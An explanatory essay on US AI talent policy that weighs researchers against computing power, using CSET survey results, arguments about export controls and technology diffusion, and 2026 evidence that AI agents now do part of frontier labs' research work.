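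The bidding for AI researchers in 2025 made this belief much harder to dismiss. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. A company would hardly pay that much if it thought several good engineers could do the same work. But it may partly be paying for an advantage over its rivals, and the United States gains no talent when a researcher moves from one American company to another.

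Deitke had recently left a doctoral program, so his case is also a poor argument for requiring advanced degrees. Companies were bidding for proven research ability, which often comes with a doctorate but doesn't depend on finishing one. Gehlhaus's criticism of degree requirements is therefore compatible with the importance of exceptional researchers. Their importance is a bigger problem for her emphasis on breadth, at least where the goal is to build the most advanced models. More project managers or certified technicians can help companies and the military use AI, but they can't replace the people who invent new methods.

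### Are there still entry-level jobs?

A certificate or a community college program is of little use if employers don't hire beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent since late 2022. More experienced developers did much better. AI is a plausible cause, but technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

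The class of 2026 entered a tightening job market in which employers increasingly wanted AI skills, according to CSET's *Entry-level jobs calling for AI skills nearly doubled from a year ago* (2026), a notice about a CNBC article. A survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, cited by Revelio Labs, found that more than one-third of entry-level openings required AI skills in spring 2026, nearly three times the share six months earlier. Work rarely changes that fast, so some of the increase may be fashion. CSET has warned that postings can reflect hype or list skills that the job hardly uses.

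These changes could help people with certificates, because a short course can adapt to new tools faster than a four-year degree. But when openings are scarce, employers can choose among many graduates who have both AI skills and a degree. Competition from these graduates seems to be the stronger effect for now, because employers were reluctant to hire on certifications even when technical jobs were growing quickly.

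AI may also make it harder for workers without degrees to move into better-paid jobs. More than 15 million of them have jobs that are highly exposed to AI, according to *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 11 million of these workers are in "Gateway" occupations, where people have traditionally built the skills for better-paid work, and almost half of the routes from such jobs to higher-paying ones are also highly exposed. Exposure means that AI could affect a job's tasks, not that the job will disappear. But it makes apprenticeships and employer-provided training a safer choice for these workers than a certificate alone, because both come with a job.

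## How did CSET weigh talent against computing power, and does that hold now?

Apprenticeships and fellowships compete with chips and data centers for money and political attention, and CSET studied both talent and computing power. Helen Toner, who has worked there since it opened in 2019 and became interim executive director in 2025, described its approach in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. A data science team supplies much of the evidence, China specialists work throughout the organization, and researchers publish and brief policymakers.

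CSET researchers often describe AI as a triad of algorithms, data and computing power. Ben Buchanan set out the idea in a 2020 CSET paper, summing up modern AI as computing power that runs algorithms that learn from data. Each part gives a government different policy options. It can open its data to researchers or restrict what leaves the country, and it can keep chips from a rival. Talent enters the triad chiefly as the source of algorithms. Algorithms are ideas, which are hard to stop at a border, so a government that wants better ones mainly has to educate, recruit and keep the people who invent them.

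Chips are the easiest of the three to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and most of those companies are in the United States or allied countries. CSET researchers were writing about export controls on semiconductors in 2020, two years before the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

Gehlhaus's workforce research was part of the same national security program, but it aimed to add to what the United States has rather than take something away from a rival, as export controls do. The Commerce Department can impose an export control within months, while Gehlhaus's approach would work over years or decades through schools, community colleges and scholarships. Because she treated education policy as security policy, she had to persuade governors and school boards as well as defense officials. Many of the workers she counted also fit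 poorly into the triad of algorithms, data and compute. A purchasing agent, for example, supplies none of these but may decide whether a government agency buys an AI system that works.

### What did AI researchers lack in 2022?

Some of Gehlhaus's CSET colleagues compared talent and compute directly in two papers that she did not write. Micah Musser led a survey of AI researchers, which CSET published in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the same responses for an academic conference.

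The survey team gathered email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. They ran most of the survey in June and July 2022. In all, 410 people finished it and 123 answered part of it. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

Ninety percent of respondents said that specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 percent of unique data. This comparison is weaker than it looks because respondents rated each factor separately, and few researchers would say that skill didn't matter to their best work.

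When asked what they would do first if their project's budget doubled, 52 percent of respondents said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

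The team also asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agreed it drove the past decade | Strongly agreed it would drive the next |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

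Respondents expected better algorithms to contribute most to AI progress over the next decade and more researchers to contribute least. This makes the survey hard to cite in support of a larger workforce. Respondents did want skilled people on their own projects, and better algorithms need people to invent them, so their answers favor able researchers over numerous ones. When they chose what the government should provide, 325 picked grants, 268 picked compute and only 148 picked technical staff.

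The survey has other limits. It ended about four months before ChatGPT came out, and the responses came from fewer than 2 percent of the addresses the team had gathered. Researchers may also overrate their profession's importance. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explained that academics without much compute had already chosen subfields and projects that didn't need it. A researcher who gave up on training large models years ago wouldn't report a shortage of compute.

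The survey's biggest limit is that typical AI research differs from training the most advanced models. Respondents who used the most compute worried the most about getting enough, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that compute was constraining progress toward more general models. They thought this affected a small minority of researchers, but that minority is building the systems where American policymakers most want to lead.

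Musser argued that policymakers paid too much attention to those systems. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, he pointed out that about 75 percent of the latest models in a widely used database were language models, although far fewer than 75 percent of researchers worked on them. He wanted more support for neglected subjects such as AI safety, which often need less compute. He suggested relieving the talent shortage with more skilled immigration in the short term and with education and workforce programs in the medium term, much as Gehlhaus had.

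CSET concluded that compute isn't an "all-purpose lever" and that talent is more important "in some ways". The survey supports this conclusion for American AI research as a whole in 2022, but it can't show that talent mattered more than compute at the companies building the largest models, then or now.

### Why do others put chips first?

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council and then joined the AI company Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the race to build the most advanced AI depends on power, talent and chips. He argued that China already has very talented engineers, electricity and capital, so its constraint is hardware. He therefore wanted the United States to keep its lead in chips for as long as possible.

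Chhabra's argument depends on his view that both countries have plenty of talent, not on a claim that talent is unimportant. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the general point that AI is only as strong as its weakest input. A lab needs both engineers and chips to run their experiments, so adding more of one does little if it lacks the other.

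Chhabra's argument is compatible with the CSET survey because an input's value depends on how much of the others a country already has. American researchers could be short of people while Chinese companies were short of chips, and neither shortage would show which input matters more in general.

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and gains commercially if they can't buy the best chips, which is a reason to treat Chhabra's view with some care. But he also saw almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own, so export controls would delay China without securing a permanent lead. That weakens the case for relying on chips alone. If China catches up in chips, the supply of engineers will matter more, and ARI estimates that China had 7 million software engineers in 2023, while America had 4 million.

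The usefulness of the time would depend on how fast AI advances. Chhabra expected "transformative capabilities" within about three years of the September 2025 interview. New fellowships and school courses take longer than that to produce researchers, so if Chhabra was right, most of Gehlhaus's proposals would come too late to affect who develops those capabilities first. They could still affect how the country uses the technology afterward.

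### Does a country need the best AI or the widest use of it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that wide use matters more. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines how past industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. Ding thinks the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, rather than from dominating an important new industry, which is the usual explanation for how a country gets ahead. General-purpose technologies raise productivity across the economy only after many industries have adapted to them, which can take decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented more of it.

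Ding argues that some countries spread technology better than others mainly because they have a larger supply of ordinary engineering skill. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of science and in the chemical industry, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more effectively by training a broad base of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, while the United States spread computing more widely and trained more software engineers.

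This is Ding's argument, not Gehlhaus's, but it supports her emphasis on breadth better than the one she and her colleagues offered in 2021. It explains why community college graduates, product managers and state universities could matter to national power even if none of them contributes to a breakthrough. ARI gives a recent example. OpenAI made GPT-3 available to programmers in 2020, but AI reached a mass audience only when the company released ChatGPT, with a simple interface, in late 2022. The model had also improved, so the interface wasn't the only cause, but product work clearly mattered.

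Gehlhaus could not adopt Ding's argument without giving up the claim that AI is unique among emerging technologies, because the argument depends on AI resembling electricity and computing.

Ding's argument also gives little support to claims about frontier research, because a country could spread AI widely while relying on models that others developed. Ding draws on only a few historical cases. Engineers had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas many people can use a chatbot without training. If AI keeps getting easier to use, broad technical skill may matter less for its spread than it did for earlier technologies. But some of the need will probably remain, because connecting AI to a hospital's records or an army's supply system still takes people who understand both.

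### What if compute can do the research?

The debate so far has treated researchers and compute as separate. But AI companies now get some of their research labor by paying for compute to run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and monitor the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help. The share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. Success rates also differed by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but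 only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, more than four times the average U.S. salary for a computer and information research scientist. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own agents, but it is still spending money on compute that it might once have spent on staff.

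Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, more than additional computing power, had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. In the CSET survey, 53 percent had strongly expected algorithms to drive the next decade, so on this point the respondents look right. This supports the case for talent, since people invent algorithms, but does not settle it. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

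Karthik Tadepalli explains the relationship with a simple model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). The rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

research labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone speeds up progress by about 46 percent, doubling compute alone speeds it up by about 37 percent, and doubling both doubles the pace of progress. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but they illustrate why a lab can't get far by adding only people or only chips.

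The value of some algorithms also depends on compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes methods that help little in small models and a great deal in large ones. A talented researcher without much compute might test such a method, see almost no benefit and drop it.

CSET suggested in May 2023 that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. This may have been correct for individual training runs. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. But slower growth in training runs didn't make compute less important, because companies also need it for experiments, agents and customers. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending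 is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The estimate bears on how much research labor AI can replace, but it didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

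Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, worked out what such an increase would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone means improving them perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would now take ten times the labor. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

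Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less of the acceleration. He calculates that AI's share falls from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than half if Anthropic expanded its research compute as its researchers became more productive. But his alternative explanation is more compute rather than more people, so it doesn't support the case for talent either.

How AI agents affect the talent argument depends on whether they replace researchers or only assist them. If agents could do all the research, compute would supply both inputs in Tadepalli's model. Doubling compute would then double progress, and hiring another researcher would add almost nothing. If agents still need people to choose the problems and judge the results, good researchers become more valuable because each one directs far more work.

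For now, the evidence mostly fits the second case. OpenAI researchers complained about agents' poor judgment and said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. The uneven success rates also fit Toner's view that AI may stay very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would make a fully automated researcher less likely. But this may not last. The researchers said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

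OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute, so they would sooner lose a given share of their colleagues than of their compute. In 2022, most respondents to the CSET survey would have spent extra money on people first. The contrast suggests that the CSET result doesn't describe a leading AI company in 2026, though the two surveys asked different questions, and OpenAI's staff may take talent for granted because the company already employs many exceptional researchers.

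Agents threaten some kinds of talent more than others. In the CSET survey, the 52 percent who would have hired first included people who wanted programmers and engineers, and a lab can now buy compute to do some of that work. This weakens the case for training many more ordinary technical workers to do AI research, though not necessarily for training them to apply AI elsewhere. The case for a smaller number of experts is stronger, at least while agents make mistakes that only experts can catch. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

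If AI agents replace many researchers, a lead in chips would also become a lead in research labor, and China's larger number of engineers would matter less in frontier research. Export controls would then limit how many research agents a Chinese company could run, as well as how large a model it could train.
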